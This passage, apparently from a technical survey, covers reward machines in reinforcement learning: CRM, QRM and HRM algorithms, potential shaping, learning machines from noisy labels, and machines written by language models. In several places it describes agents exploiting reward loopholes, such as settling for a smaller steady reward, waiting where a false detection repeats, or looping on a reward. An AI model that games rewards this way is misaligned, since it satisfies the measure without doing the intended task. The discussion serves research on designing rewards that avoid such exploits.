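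In tests where a simulated robot had to visit up to five destinations in sequence, SPECTRL came close to a 100% success rate in all five runs on the five easier tasks, and in four of five runs on the two hardest. Two earlier methods did poorly when the robot had to return to a place and then go somewhere new. Their policies received only the robot's position and fuel as input, so the comparison partly measures the benefit of memory. Without shaping, the agent learned only if it completed the task by chance.

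### Formulas as event detectors

Gómez Ruiz, Dang and Donzé (2026), in *On Tackling Complex Tasks with Reward Machines and Signal Temporal Logics*, argue that translating temporal logic into machines typically produces large automata that hide the meaning of the original task. They instead write a small machine by hand and define its input events with formulas in signal temporal logic (STL), which describes real-valued signals over time intervals. In a driving simulator, one event is "a car ahead has been too close for ten steps". An STL formula has a robustness value, which measures the margin by which it is true or false. If the formula is "speed above 25" and the speed is 27, the robustness is 2.

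In one test, Gómez Ruiz and colleagues used a cart with a pole balanced on it. The cart had to visit region A on the left, then move to region B on the right and stay there. It earned a reward of 1 per step at first, 2 per step after reaching A and 10 per step in B. Some agents stopped after reaching A and kept earning 2 per step. The researchers therefore added a second machine that ends the episode if the cart stays on the left for 300 steps in a row, starting between steps 100 and 200. All ten training runs with this rule reached a total reward of about 3,000, while some runs without it stayed at around 800.

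The small machine's state no longer contains everything relevant about the past, because an event such as "too close for ten steps" depends on history that the machine doesn't track. Gómez Ruiz and colleagues recommend formulas over short periods and suggest giving the agent the formulas' robustness values as extra inputs.

They also trained agents to fetch a key and open a door. On the largest grid, the average reward over five runs each was 0.98 for agents with the machine and 0.20 for plain PPO. This is little evidence about STL itself, since an ordinary reward machine with the propositions "has key" and "door open" could express the same task.

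### Machines built from plans

All these methods require the designer to decide how much of the task to spell out. The formula "eventually has_bridge" translates into a two-state machine that gives the agent no guidance. The wood-and-iron formula gives more guidance, but it rules out any other way of making a bridge.

*Maximally Permissive Reward Machines* (Varricchione, Alechina and colleagues, 2024) uses a planning program to find the alternative ways to complete a task. The designer specifies what each abstract action requires and what it changes. For example, using the factory requires wood and iron, consumes them and produces a bridge. In the paper's version of the Minecraft-like world, the agent can also make a rope bridge from wood and grass at the toolshed. The planner finds both methods, and since the agent can collect the materials for each in either order, there are four possible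 sequences.

The machine built from all these plans lets the agent follow any of them. It gives a reward of −1 per step until the task is complete, so faster routes get a higher total reward. Its states record the order in which the agent collected items, so the machine for the bridge task has nine states. Two pairs of these states differ only in that order, and merging each pair would leave seven.

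The best policy for this machine is at least as good as the best policy for a machine built from any single plan, because the agent can still follow that plan. If the designer's description includes every event that matters for the fastest solution, the best policy for the machine is also the best for the task. But if the description leaves out grass, for example, the planner can't find the rope bridge.

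Agents trained with all plans earned higher rewards than agents trained with single plans in tests on three tasks, each with ten maps of 41 by 41 cells. On one map, the task was to collect either gold or a gem. The agent with all plans collected the gem in 60 steps. An agent that had to get gold using a rope bridge took 63 steps, and one that had to use an iron bridge couldn't complete the task after 10 million training steps.

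However, the agents with all plans learned more slowly in every task because they had more options to explore. The number of plans can also grow exponentially with the number of abstract actions, which limits the method to fairly short descriptions of the world.

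## Learning algorithms that use the structure of a reward machine

The simplest algorithm for learning with a reward machine uses only the machine's current state. Others also use its transitions to create extra training examples, divide the task into parts or compute a shaping reward. Toro Icarte and colleagues developed and compared algorithms of each kind.

### The product baseline

The product baseline is ordinary Q-learning on the product of environment and machine. After each step, the program takes the reward r and the next machine state u′ from the reward machine and corrects one entry:

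Q(s, u, a) ← Q(s, u, a) + α · ( r + γ · max Q(s′, u′, a′) − Q(s, u, a) )

If s′ or u′ is terminal, the target is r alone.

The baseline learns nothing about a machine state until the agent reaches it. In the coffee task, every entry for "with coffee" keeps its starting value until the agent first picks up coffee.

### One step, several training examples

Counterfactual experiences for reward machines (CRM) removes this delay by looking up what each real step would have produced from the other machine states. With the resulting reward r̄ and next machine state ū′, the program corrects one entry for every machine state ū:

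Q(s, ū, a) ← Q(s, ū, a) + α · ( r̄ + γ · max Q(s′, ū′, a′) − Q(s, ū, a) )

In the coffee task, each real step therefore gives two training examples, whether or not the agent has coffee.

| Real step | Example for u₀ (no coffee) | Example for u₁ (with coffee) |
|---|---|---|
| Left from (4, 6) onto the coffee machine | reward 0, moves to u₁ | reward 0, stays in u₁ |
| Down from (4, 5) into the office | reward 0, stays in u₀ | reward 1, episode ends |
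| Onto a decoration | reward 0, episode ends | reward 0, episode ends |

Suppose an agent without coffee walks from (4, 6) down to the office three times in one episode, with α = 0.5, γ = 0.9 and all entries starting at 0. The product baseline learns nothing from these walks, because every target is 0. With CRM, the "with coffee" entry for the last move rises to 0.5, 0.75 and then 0.875, and the entry for the preceding move reaches 0.45 by the third walk. When the agent later carries coffee into (4, 6) for the first time, the highest entry there is already the one for moving toward the office.

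Toro Icarte and colleagues prove that CRM with tabular Q-learning converges to an optimal policy, under the usual condition that the agent keeps trying every action in every state. The convergence proof for Q-learning requires the next state in each training example to be sampled with the right probabilities. CRM's examples meet this requirement because the environment moves from s to s′ with the same probability whatever the machine state is, so a step taken in u₀ is an equally valid sample for u₁.

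The theorem covers only the limit of endless training, so it doesn't estimate how many steps CRM saves. *Provably Efficient Exploration in Reward Machines with Low Regret* (2024) gives guarantees on learning speed for two other algorithms that use the machine's structure, in tasks scored by long-run average reward. The guarantees limit regret, which is the reward an agent loses during learning compared with the best policy. They are much better than those of existing baselines, although the agent does not know the machine in advance and observes only its current state.

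The proof for CRM fails if the machine state affects how the environment behaves, as with the disappearing boxes in the delivery task. Corazza, Kaminskyi and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning*, study another such case, a medical gridworld in which visiting certain gene sites in the right order permanently changes the course of a disease. Before the change, the patient's symptoms worsen with probability 0.75 per step, and afterwards they improve with probability 0.75. A step taken before the change is therefore misleading about what would happen after it, and counterfactual updates are valid only between automaton states with the same environment probabilities.

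CRM also needs an off-policy algorithm, since the agent chose its action for the real machine state and might have chosen differently in other machine states. DQN and DDPG can add the extra examples to their replay buffers. PPO, which is on-policy, can't use them in this way.

### QRM, the predecessor of CRM

Q-learning for reward machines (QRM) is an earlier version of the idea behind CRM. It keeps a separate Q-function for each machine state and uses every real step to update all of them. With tables, QRM is identical to CRM, because storing the Q-values in several tables instead of one does not change them.

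QRM and CRM differ when neural networks replace the tables. QRM trains one network per machine state, while CRM trains a single network that takes the machine state as an input. In a test with the moving coloured balls, they performed about equally well, but CRM needed a larger network, with three layers of 1,024 units compared with six layers of 64 in each QRM network. CRM is much easier to program. Toro Icarte and colleagues did not test QRM on the cheetah robot because it was unclear how to combine QRM with DDPG.

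### A separate policy for each transition

Hierarchical reinforcement learning for reward machines (HRM) learns one policy, called an option, for each transition from one machine state to another. A high-level policy chooses an option, which then controls the agent until the machine state changes or the episode ends.

The machine for bringing both coffee and mail has five such transitions: getting coffee first, getting mail first, getting mail after coffee, getting coffee after mail, and going to the office with both. The high-level policy chooses among them based partly on the agent's position. In principle, each of the four ordinary machine states also has an option for staying in it. Toro Icarte and colleagues left these options out of their experiments, along with those for breaking decorations, because no good policy needs them.

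An option receives the machine's reward, plus a bonus r⁺ when it causes the intended transition or an adjustment r⁻ when it causes a different one. In the gridworlds, r⁺ was 1 and r⁻ was 0. As in CRM, every real step trains all the options.

The high-level policy learns only from the machine's reward. If an option v starts in (s, u), runs for k steps and ends in (s′, u′), the update is

Q(s, u, v) ← Q(s, u, v) + α · ( R + γᵏ · max Q(s′, u′, v′) − Q(s, u, v) )

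where R is the discounted sum of the rewards during those k steps. If the episode has ended, the target is R alone.

The agent can learn quickly this way because it gets a bonus for each stage of the task. But an option isn't rewarded for leaving the agent well placed for the next stage. The office map has more than one coffee machine. Toro Icarte and colleagues mark a route on it that HRM would learn, via the nearest machine, and a better one via another.

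For example, suppose the nearer machine is 4 steps from the agent and 12 steps from the office, while the other is 6 steps from the agent and only 4 from the office. With γ = 0.9, the values are:

| Route | Value to the "get coffee" option | Value for the whole task |
|---|---|---|
| Nearer machine, delivery on step 16 | 0.73 | 0.21 |
| Farther machine, delivery on step 10 | 0.59 | 0.39 |

The option gets its bonus on reaching either coffee machine, so it learns to go to the nearer one. The high-level policy can't correct this because it has only one option for getting coffee. In CRM's table, the value of picking up coffee includes the walk to the office, so CRM compares the values in the last column and learns the shorter overall route.

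A designer could avoid this mistake by using different propositions and reward machine states for the two coffee machines, so that the high-level policy has an option for each. But the designer would have to notice that the choice of coffee machine matters, and the reward machine would be larger.

### Computing a potential from the machine

The transitions can also supply a potential for reward shaping. Camacho and colleagues treat the reward machine as a small MDP in which the agent can make any set of propositions true in a single step. They then calculate a value v(u) for each machine state by value iteration, which repeats the following update until nothing changes:

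v(u) ← max over σ of [ δᵣ(u, σ) + γ · v(δᵤ(u, σ)) ]

Terminal states have value 0. Because the calculation ignores the map, it needs no experience in the environment but works only for simple reward machines.

In the coffee task with γ = 0.9, an agent that has coffee could reach the office on the next step, so v(u₁) = 1. An agent without coffee needs one more step, so v(u₀) = 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. Camacho and colleagues use the negative of these values as the potential, which gives −0.9 for u₀, −1.0 for u₁ and 0 for the terminal states. The table also shows the effect of reversing the sign.

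| Event | Task reward | Shaping reward with Φ = −v | Shaping reward with Φ = v |
|---|---|---|---|
| No coffee yet, no change | 0 | 0.09 | −0.09 |
| Picks up coffee | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Breaks a decoration without coffee | 0 | 0.9 | −0.9 |
| Has coffee, no change | 0 | 0.1 | −0.1 |
| Breaks a decoration with coffee | 0 | 1.0 | −1.0 |
| Delivers coffee | 1 | 1.0 | −1.0 |

For example, an agent that moves around without finding coffee gets 0.9 × (−0.9) + 0.9 = 0.09 per step with Φ = −v.

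The values of 0.9 and 1.0 for breaking a decoration are potentials. The potential is 0 in every terminal state, so shaping changes the return of every policy by the same amount and adds no incentive to break decorations.

| Behaviour | Task reward only | Φ = −v | Φ = v |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breaks a decoration on the first step | 0 | 0.9 | −0.9 |
| Walks around forever without coffee | 0 | 0.9 | −0.9 |
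| Delivers coffee on the tenth step | 0.39 | 1.29 | −0.51 |

An agent that breaks a decoration gets its 0.9 immediately and nothing afterwards, while one that avoids breaking any gets the same 0.9 in small amounts and can also earn the task reward. With either sign, delivering coffee on the tenth step is better than the other two behaviours by 0.39.

Toro Icarte and colleagues say the minus sign encourages the agent to move toward completing the task, but the individual rewards don't really support this. Picking up coffee earns 0, less than the 0.09 for doing nothing useful, and breaking a decoration earns a large reward. Reversing the sign gives a more helpful order, in which picking up coffee earns more than wandering around, which earns more than breaking a decoration. Delivery then has a total reward of 0, again the highest for an agent with coffee.

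But the minus sign has an advantage in their gridworld experiments, where all the Q-values start at 2. By Wiewiora's result on starting values, shaping with Φ = −v is equivalent to starting at 1.1 for u₀ and 1.0 for u₁ without shaping. The true values in the coffee task are at most 0.9 for u₀ and 1 for u₁, so these starting values are still high enough to make the agent explore, and they need less correction than 2 would. The reversed sign would be equivalent to starting at 2.9 and 3.0, which are further from the true values. This may be part of why the shaping helped in the gridworlds.

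If the entries started at 0 instead, the minus sign would at first make the agent favour breaking decorations. With α = 0.5, breaking a decoration once without coffee would raise that move's entry to 0.45, while an ordinary move's entry would rise only to 0.045. The agent would then tend to break the same decoration again until it learned that other behaviour brings as much reward.

### Results in the gridworlds

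Camacho and colleagues compared Q-learning, QRM and QRM with shaping in two gridworlds (the office and the Minecraft-like world) and in the box of moving balls, running each method 30 times per domain. The agents had to learn several tasks, switching to another after each episode. QRM learned far faster than Q-learning. Shaping improved QRM further in both gridworlds but not in the box of moving balls, the only domain that used neural networks.

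Toro Icarte and colleagues then ran a larger set of tests with CRM and HRM. The office had four tasks: delivering coffee, delivering mail, delivering both, and patrolling the four marked locations. In every task, breaking a decoration ended the attempt. Across 60 runs, CRM quickly learned to solve all four tasks optimally and did much better than the product baseline. HRM learned faster at first but converged to worse policies. Shaping helped CRM and the baseline but made HRM worse, and the researchers could not fully explain why.

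Learning several tasks together favours CRM, because each real step can also provide examples for the machines of the other tasks. Another 60 trials therefore used only the coffee-and-mail task. CRM still did better than the baseline, but by a smaller margin. HRM again learned faster at first than CRM without shaping, but CRM later overtook it.

The Minecraft-like world had ten tasks, such as making a bridge or an axe. Over six runs on each of ten random maps, the methods ranked similarly, but the advantage over the baseline was much larger. Rewards are rarer in this world, and Toro Icarte and colleagues describe plain Q-learning as hopeless there.

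How serious HRM's detours appear depends on the metric. If the best policy takes 100 steps and HRM takes 104, HRM's average reward per step is 96% of the optimum, but its discounted return is 66% of the optimum with γ = 0.9 and 41% with γ = 0.8. The researchers reported average reward per step for this reason.

### Moving balls and the cheetah robot

In the box of moving balls, the agent controls a white ball by changing its velocity. Toro Icarte and colleagues used Double DQN, a variant of DQN that overestimates values less. They trained agents on ten tasks together, with two runs on each of ten maps. CRM again found the best policies, though HRM learned faster at first. CRM was also best when the agent trained only on the strict red, green and blue task.

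This time, shaping made every method worse in the ten-task test. Starting values may again be part of the reason, since a network's estimates usually start near 0 and the positive rewards for waiting or failing can mislead the agent early in training. Neither study tested this explanation. Toro Icarte and colleagues conclude that, across all their experiments, shaping helped in discrete domains but not in continuous ones.

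The cheetah robot had two tasks, with 20 runs of each method. In the lap task, it had 1,000 steps to run back and forth between A and B. Plain DDPG had failed to learn this task. By the end of training, CRM completed about nine laps and HRM about six.

CRM gives the learner more examples of the lap reward. If a robot that is supposed to run to B accidentally moves back over A, CRM also trains on that step as if the machine were in its other state, where the step would have completed a lap and earned 1000. CRM also learns to slow down before each turning point, whereas HRM's options only have to reach A or B, so the robot arrives at full speed and overshoots.

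The second task was designed to suit HRM. The robot had to pass B, C, D and E in turn and reach F, where it received the only large reward, 1000. Until the robot reaches F, CRM has no successful step to learn from, because no machine state would have given that reward for any step so far. HRM gives a bonus at each point, and running at full speed past B, C, D and E is close to the best policy for the whole task. HRM reached F in fewer than 90 steps on average. CRM reached it in about 120 steps in some runs, but was unreliable.

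### The computing cost

CRM and HRM need fewer steps in the environment, but they do more calculation per step. With tables, CRM makes one update for each machine state and HRM one for each transition, whereas the baseline makes only one in total. Toro Icarte and colleagues measured these average training times without shaping:

| Domain | Product baseline | CRM | HRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office, one task | 2.5 seconds | 11.9 seconds | 16.1 seconds |
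| Office, four tasks | 2.9 seconds | 32.1 seconds | 38.6 seconds |
| Minecraft-like world, one task | 0.9 minutes | 6.3 minutes | 8.8 minutes |
| Minecraft-like world, ten tasks | 1.3 minutes | 49.2 minutes | 62.4 minutes |
| Moving balls, one task | 3.1 hours | 3.4 hours | 3.8 hours |
| Moving balls, ten tasks | 3.1 hours | 23.4 hours | 37.1 hours |
| Cheetah, laps | 7.7 hours | 6.4 hours | 5.2 hours |
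| Cheetah, reaching F | 7.1 hours | 7.4 hours | 5.7 hours |

The extra computation is greatest with many tasks, because the program creates examples for every state of every task's reward machine. These calculations can run in parallel, so better hardware reduces the added running time. The extra computation would often be worthwhile on a physical robot, where each step takes real time and causes wear.

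In the neural-network tests, CRM also trained on larger batches. In the moving-balls task, the baseline used 32 stored examples per update, while CRM used 32 for each machine state. Part of CRM's advantage could therefore come from more training per step, and the experiments don't separate this from the value of the counterfactual examples.

### Tests of counterfactual examples since 2025

A network that sees enough of the past could in principle do without a reward machine. Krug and Neider gave a DQN agent the last 100 environment states, which should have covered everything relevant in their tasks, but it still did worse than QRM with neural networks. A longer history would have made the network harder to train, and a designer often can't know in advance how much history is enough.

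Counterfactual examples also help when the machine tracks a safety rule. In one *RECREG* gridworld, the agent had to learn both a task policy and a backup policy for avoiding violations. Without counterfactual examples, learning was slow and the probability of staying safe was low, because the backup policy also took longer to learn. Automated shaping based on values from value iteration destabilised learning there, but a potential based on the number of transitions needed to return to the automaton's initial state improved learning with both algorithms tested.

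*About Time* (2025) extends the idea to reward machines with clocks, which can express deadlines and delays. After each step, the learner creates extra examples with other clock values and waiting times. The experiments used two small domains, including a taxi task with time limits for picking up and delivering a passenger. The extra examples did not vary the machine state, in order to isolate the effect of the clocks. They led to significantly higher returns and shorter episodes.

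None of these methods helps if the agent never reaches a place that matters to the machine, as in the cheetah's second task. Hindsight experience replay, an older method for robots, can turn such failures into successes by treating a place the robot did reach as if it had been the goal. On its own, it can't express a task such as reaching a goal while avoiding certain objects. *Do It for HER* (Olivieri, Gianola and colleagues, 2026) combines it with CRM. The task formulas can contain numerical conditions, such as being within a certain distance of given coordinates, so the goals have values that hindsight replay can change. In continuous control tasks with complex goals, the combination did better than CRM alone.

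### When subtasks can come in any order

The number of examples that CRM creates grows with the number of machine states, which becomes a problem when a task has many subtasks in no fixed order. Levina and colleagues compared CRM, HRM and the product baseline with their own QCoRM, which learns one policy per subtask and chooses the order separately. They ran each method ten times, for up to a million steps per run. The paper calls the product baseline QRM, so its weak results for "QRM" do not apply to the QRM described above.

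In the delivery task, HRM learned fastest with two boxes but failed with eight. QCoRM found an optimal policy in both cases, followed by CRM. The standard reward machine did not fit in memory with more than five boxes, so CRM could handle eight only with a version that merges equivalent states. With coffee deliveries to several offices, HRM again converged to worse policies and the product baseline was slowest.

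The cheetah robot had to visit three or four positions in any order. With three positions, CRM initially learned faster than QCoRM, but only QCoRM succeeded with four. The running times of CRM and HRM grew exponentially with the number of subtasks, while QCoRM's grew linearly.

QCoRM has separate policies for its subtasks, so it could easily have the same problem as HRM. To prevent this, it lowers the reward for completing a subtask when the whole episode takes longer than the best ones so far. When Levina and colleagues removed this adjustment, the robot ran to the leftmost position without slowing down, which made its performance over the whole episode worse.

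The QCoRM paper includes a proof that, in the tabular case, the adjustment preserves the best policy for the whole task. This seems doubtful when the best way to do a subtask depends on what comes next. For instance, the best coffee machine may depend on which office still needs a delivery, but QCoRM's policy for fetching coffee receives only the environment state. If that state doesn't show which deliveries remain, the policy has to choose the same machine whichever office is left.

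Varricchione and colleagues also found that hierarchical learning helped in a task with many stages. They adapted HRM to pushdown reward machines and tested it on delivering packages to a random sequence of locations. By the end of training, the hierarchical agents had learned the task, while agents using Q-learning with the same machines performed worse but were still improving.

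## Where the events and the machines come from

A reward machine reads only the propositions that the labelling function returns, which were assumed to be correct in the examples so far. In the coffee task, a single labelling error can spoil a whole episode.

Suppose the coffee detector fires by mistake while the agent crosses an empty cell. The machine moves from u₀ (no coffee yet) to u₁ (has coffee). None of its transitions lead back, so it stays in the wrong state for the rest of the episode. The agent then heads straight for the office. If the machine computes the reward, it outputs 1 and the episode ends without a delivery. If the environment determines the reward, the agent gets 0 and has no reason to fetch coffee, because its input still shows that it has some. A missed detection does less harm, since the agent can step onto the coffee machine again.

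Suppose the detector has a false-positive rate of 1%, so it fires on 1% of the steps without coffee, and its errors are independent. The chance of at least one false detection in 100 such steps is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Over 500 steps, the limit Parac and colleagues set for an episode of this task, it is over 99%. Reducing the chance over 100 steps to 5% would require a false-positive rate of about 0.05%.

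### A probability for each machine state

Even an accurate sensor's detections can be weak evidence when the event is rare. Parac and colleagues consider an office with two coffee machines in 108 cells, and a sensor that is right 99% of the time whether or not there is coffee. Suppose the agent makes 10,800 visits, spread evenly over the cells. It is at a coffee machine on 200 of them, and the sensor fires on 198 of those. The sensor also fires on 106 of the other 10,600 visits, so 198 of the 304 detections, or about 65%, are correct.

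The program can therefore keep a probability for each machine state instead of committing to one. Parac and colleagues adopt this method from Li, Chen and colleagues, who compared several ways of handling unreliable labels in 2024. After each step, the program works out how likely each possible label is and uses the results to update the state probabilities along the machine's transitions. When the agent steps onto (3, 6) and the coffee sensor fires, the probability of u₁ rises from almost 0 to 0.65, and 0.35 stays on u₀. The policy takes these probabilities as input in place of the machine state. The reward becomes an expected value, so an agent that enters the office at this point gets about 0.65 if the office detector is reliable.

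A simpler method is to set a threshold and treat every proposition with a higher probability as true. With a threshold of 0.5, the 65% detection counts as certain, which brings back the original problem. The right threshold also depends on the sensor. In a test where 80% of detections were right, a threshold of 0.7 worked well, but 0.9 rejected every detection, so the agent learned nothing useful.

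Keeping probabilities also has a weakness, which Li and colleagues had already noted. The update treats every reading as independent evidence. If the agent pushes against a wall next to the coffee machine and the sensor fires twice more, the probability of u₁ rises from 0.65 to 0.88 and then to 0.96, although the agent hasn't moved. A false detection that recurs in one cell would have the same effect, so an agent could raise its expected reward by waiting there. Li and colleagues trained a recurrent network to correct for repeated readings, but the training requires perfect labels. Parac and colleagues did not address the problem and report that it had little practical effect in their experiments.

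### Finding the smallest machine that fits

Someone also has to specify the machine. If the designer can't, a program can try to infer it from traces, which record the labels in each episode and either the rewards or the outcome.

A machine with a separate state for every step of every trace would fit the data perfectly but could not predict anything about new traces, so most methods look for a small machine. According to Parac and colleagues, Xu and colleagues (2020) add one state at a time until some machine fits all the traces. Toro Icarte, Waldie and colleagues (2019) instead set a maximum number of states and treat the search as a discrete optimisation problem, an approach they returned to in 2023.

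Usually the program learns the machine and the policy together. It starts with a trivial machine, uses it to train the agent, and searches for a new machine whenever a trace contradicts the current one. Here is how this could go in the coffee task, ignoring steps without events.

| Trace | Rewards | Smallest machine that fits all traces so far |
|---|---|---|
| Coffee, office | 0, 1 | One state, which pays 1 for entering the office |
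| Office | 0 | Two states, with coffee leading from one to the other |

After the first trace, the agent learns to walk straight to the office, which produces the second trace. A one-state machine can't fit both traces, because it would have to give different rewards for the same event.

A machine that also moves to its second state when the agent enters the office without coffee would fit the two traces equally well. That machine gives a reward of 1 for the next visit to the office, so an agent trained with it is likely to try entering twice. When it does, it gets a reward of 0, and this third trace rules out the machine.

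### When the traces contain errors

This procedure fails if the labels are wrong. One false detection can make a correct machine look incorrect, and a machine that fits every trace also fits the sensor's errors. *Learning Robust Reward Machines from Noisy Labels* (Parać, Nodari and colleagues, 2024) introduced Prob-IRM, which tolerates some mismatch between the machine and the traces. It handled only small discrete environments, but Parać and colleagues have since extended it to continuous ones by using PPO.

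Prob-IRM generates ten possible traces from each episode. At each step of a trace, it includes each proposition with the probability that the proposition was true. Traces that come up more often get more weight. A logic-learning program then looks for the machine with the lowest score, which is the length of the machine's rules plus the weights of the traces it gets wrong. Getting a rare trace wrong adds little to the score, so most sensor errors have little influence.

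The program also decides when to replace a machine. At the end of each episode, it compares the probabilities over machine states with the actual outcome (success, failure or neither). It searches for a new machine when the current one gives the actual outcome a probability below about 55%, on a kind of average. This requires an error-free signal of whether the episode has ended and whether it succeeded, for instance from a person who checks.

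A good policy keeps producing nearly the same trace, so traces that show other routes or failures become rare, and the program could wrongly treat them as noise. Prob-IRM therefore adds artificial traces generated from the current machine. This made learning much faster in a task with four coloured balls.

Parac and colleagues tested the method on three office tasks and three tasks in the box of moving balls. In the main tests, only the sensor for the first event in the task was noisy (or the sensors for the first two events, if these could happen in either order), and 80%, 90% or 100% of its detections were correct. Agents with a learned machine did about as well as agents with a correct hand-written one, except when they had to visit four locations in order at the 80% level, where poor results on one set of maps lowered the average. An older method that treats its labels as correct worked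 in most tasks without noise but did much worse when there was noise. PPO with a recurrent network and no machine failed on all three office tasks at every noise level, and on the hardest ball task.

The noise levels are milder than they sound, because with two coffee machines in 108 cells, a false-positive rate of only about 0.5% per step makes 20% of a sensor's detections wrong.

At the 80% level, agents learned to visit up to three locations in order, did worse with four and mostly failed with five. The chance of a successful trace without any errors shrinks exponentially with the number of events, so longer tasks leave the program with too little clean data. They also make the search for a machine slower. In the four-location task at the 80% level, the search took 27% of the training time on average and 75% in the worst run.

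When all three sensors in the coffee task were noisy, agents with the learned machine outperformed agents with the hand-written one. In the hand-written machine, the small probability of having finished the task grew with every noisy step, which could end the episode early. The learned machine happened to slow this growth, so a machine that describes the task correctly is not always the best one for noisy sensors.

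In a more realistic test, the detectors were classifiers trained on 1,000 random episodes. Their average F1 score was 0.94 for coffee but only 0.59 for decorations. F1 combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of events detected. Neither machine led to an optimal policy here, though the learned one was only slightly worse.

Because Prob-IRM tolerates misfits, it also loses a guarantee of the method it builds on, which provably reaches a correct machine if the labels are perfect. Prob-IRM can keep switching between machines forever. Parac and colleagues give the example of a task in which the agent may visit either A or B. If adding a transition is penalized more than ignoring the rarer trace, the program alternates between a machine that accepts only A and one that accepts only B. In the long run, though, the switches need more and more new traces. The hundredth machine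 would take about 500 million, so this is unlikely to matter in practice.

### Formulas in place of detectors

Krug and Neider's symbolic reward machines need no detector because their transitions test the observation directly. The designer can list the possible conditions, such as "x is at least 5 and below 6", or supply only a template, such as a box with unknown edges. A solver then finds the edges, transitions and rewards together, again with as few machine states as possible.

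In one task, the agent had to visit the left inner office, then the right one, and then return to its starting point, for rewards of 1, 2 and 10. On a grid, the solver found machines that always gave the right rewards, and the agents learned optimal policies. With continuous coordinates, the solver placed the edges of the first box within about 0.002 of the true ones, and the agents learned good but not optimal policies. Agents that had the true machine from the start didn't learn optimal policies either, so the neural networks were probably the cause.

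Krug and Neider prove that the learned machine eventually gives the right reward on every trajectory that can occur, if the templates can express the true conditions and the agent keeps seeing every possible sequence of states. The approach depends on observations that consist of a few meaningful numbers. A box around pixel values wouldn't pick out a cup of coffee in a camera image. The solver also has to reproduce every recorded reward exactly, with no allowance for errors in the coordinates.

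### What the data cannot determine

More than one machine may fit the traces, however many there are. In the inner-office task above, the true machine has a final state in which nothing earns a reward. One learned machine lacks that state and instead gives the reward of 10 on a loop in its last working state. Both machines always give the same rewards, because the episode ends as soon as the agent gets the 10. If someone later let episodes continue, an agent with the learned machine could stand at its starting point and get 10 on every step.

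Parac and colleagues describe a more worrying case. Suppose the agent can reach the office only by way of the coffee machine. Every successful trace then contains both events, but the smallest machine that fits the traces checks only for the office event. It gives the right reward in that building but the wrong one once there is another way into the office. More episodes in the same building would not reveal the error. One remedy is to generate traces that the machine accepts but the environment can't produce, and add them as negative examples. The designer then has to choose how long these traces may be.

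Still less information is available when the program can only observe an expert. In *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories*, Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay (2026) assume that the program is given the environment's transition probabilities and the probability of each expert action after each history, but no rewards, labels or machine states. If the expert goes left or down from cell (4, 6) depending on what came before, the histories that lead to different actions must have led to different machine states.

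Shehab and colleagues prove that it is enough to consider histories of up to |S| × u² steps, where |S| is the number of environment states and u is the maximum number of machine states. With 16 environment states and at most four machine states, the limit is 256 steps. The number of histories grows exponentially with their length, so no program could check them all.

Much shorter histories were enough in the experiments. The expert patrolled four areas of a 4-by-4 grid in a fixed order. Histories of up to nine steps left 36 candidates, which differed only in the names of the machine states and labels, because there are six ways to rename the states and six ways to rename the labels. These names don't affect the agent, so the program had recovered everything it could about the structure.

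This took about 414 million pairs of histories and 25 gigabytes of memory. An active version selects which pairs to query. It favors pairs on which about half of the remaining candidates predict the same machine state and half predict different ones, so a single answer can rule out about half of the candidates. It needed about 292,000 pairs, 0.15 gigabytes of memory and half as much time. In the better of two settings, it reached the same 36 candidates in 29 of 30 trials. With randomly chosen pairs, an average of 378 candidates remained.

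Recovering the machine's structure does not determine its rewards. By the shaping theorem, adding any potential-based reward to the machine leaves the expert's best policy unchanged, so watching the expert cannot show whether its reward included one. The method also requires the expert's exact action probabilities, which in practice someone would have to estimate from a limited number of demonstrations.

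### Machines written by a language model

If a person can describe the task in words, a language model can write the machine without traces. In *ARM-FM*, Creus Castanver, Mohamed and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o a description of the task and an image of the environment. The model wrote the reward machine, Python functions that detect its events, and a short instruction for each machine state, such as "pick up a blue key". Over several rounds, a second model criticised the result and the first revised it. A person could take the critic's place in any round.

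The agent learns from the sum of the environment's reward and the machine's. Its policy receives the machine state as an embedding of the instruction rather than as a bare symbol. An embedding is a list of numbers, and instructions with similar meanings have similar embeddings, so learning to fetch a blue key can help the agent fetch a red one.

In three hard MiniGrid tasks, which involve finding keys, opening doors and moving obstacles, DQN with the generated machines reached a nearly perfect reward. Plain DQN, DQN with a curiosity bonus and a language model that chose the actions made no progress. In a three-dimensional world similar to Minecraft, PPO with a generated machine consistently collected wood, stone, iron and finally a diamond, whereas PPO alone made little progress. On most of the simulated robot-arm tasks, the machines raised the success rate over the sparse reward alone. All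 results are averages over three runs. None of the baselines received rewards for subgoals, so the comparison mostly measures how much such rewards help and is weaker evidence of whether a generated machine is as good as one written by an expert.

When a single agent had to learn ten tasks at once, it kept a high success rate only with both the machine's rewards and the embeddings. An agent trained on two tasks also completed a new task made up of familiar subgoals, without further training.

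Creus Castanver and colleagues list where people had to step in:

| Environment | Problem with the first machine | What a person did |
|---|---|---|
| DoorKey | None | Checked the machine after three rounds |
| UnlockPickup | No transition for dropping the key | Asked for one |
| KeyCorridor | Too few intermediate rewards | Suggested rewarding new rooms or doors |
| Minecraft-like world | None | Nothing |
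| Robot arm | Rewards led to grasping the object without moving it | Changed the sizes of the rewards |
| XLand-MiniGrid, 1,000 tasks | Varied with the model that wrote it | Nothing, as another model judged the results |

The error in UnlockPickup has the same effect as the false coffee detection. Once the agent drops the key, the machine is in the wrong state, even if every detector works perfectly.

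For XLand-MiniGrid, open models of different sizes wrote the machines, and the larger ones got them right far more often. Mistral-Small was better at constructing the machine than at writing the code for its events. A Qwen model judged the results, and one of the models it rated highly was also a Qwen model, so the ratings might favour that family. No person checked the 1,000 machines.

Creus Castanver and colleagues also argue that their machines preserve the best policy. They require that no loop in the machine has a positive total reward and that the final reward is larger than everything the agent can collect without finishing. In UnlockPickup, for example, picking up the key earns 0.1 and losing it costs 0.1. These conditions prevent the endless loops of the bicycle agent, but with discounting they don't always preserve the best policy. Suppose the goal is worth 1 and γ = 0.99. One route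 picks up the key on step 1 and reaches the goal on step 21, while another picks up the key on step 15 and reaches the goal on step 20. The second is better for the task, but the key bonus gives the first a higher discounted return (0.918 versus 0.913). The agent loses only one step here, but it would lose more with bigger bonuses.

### Labels from a vision-language model

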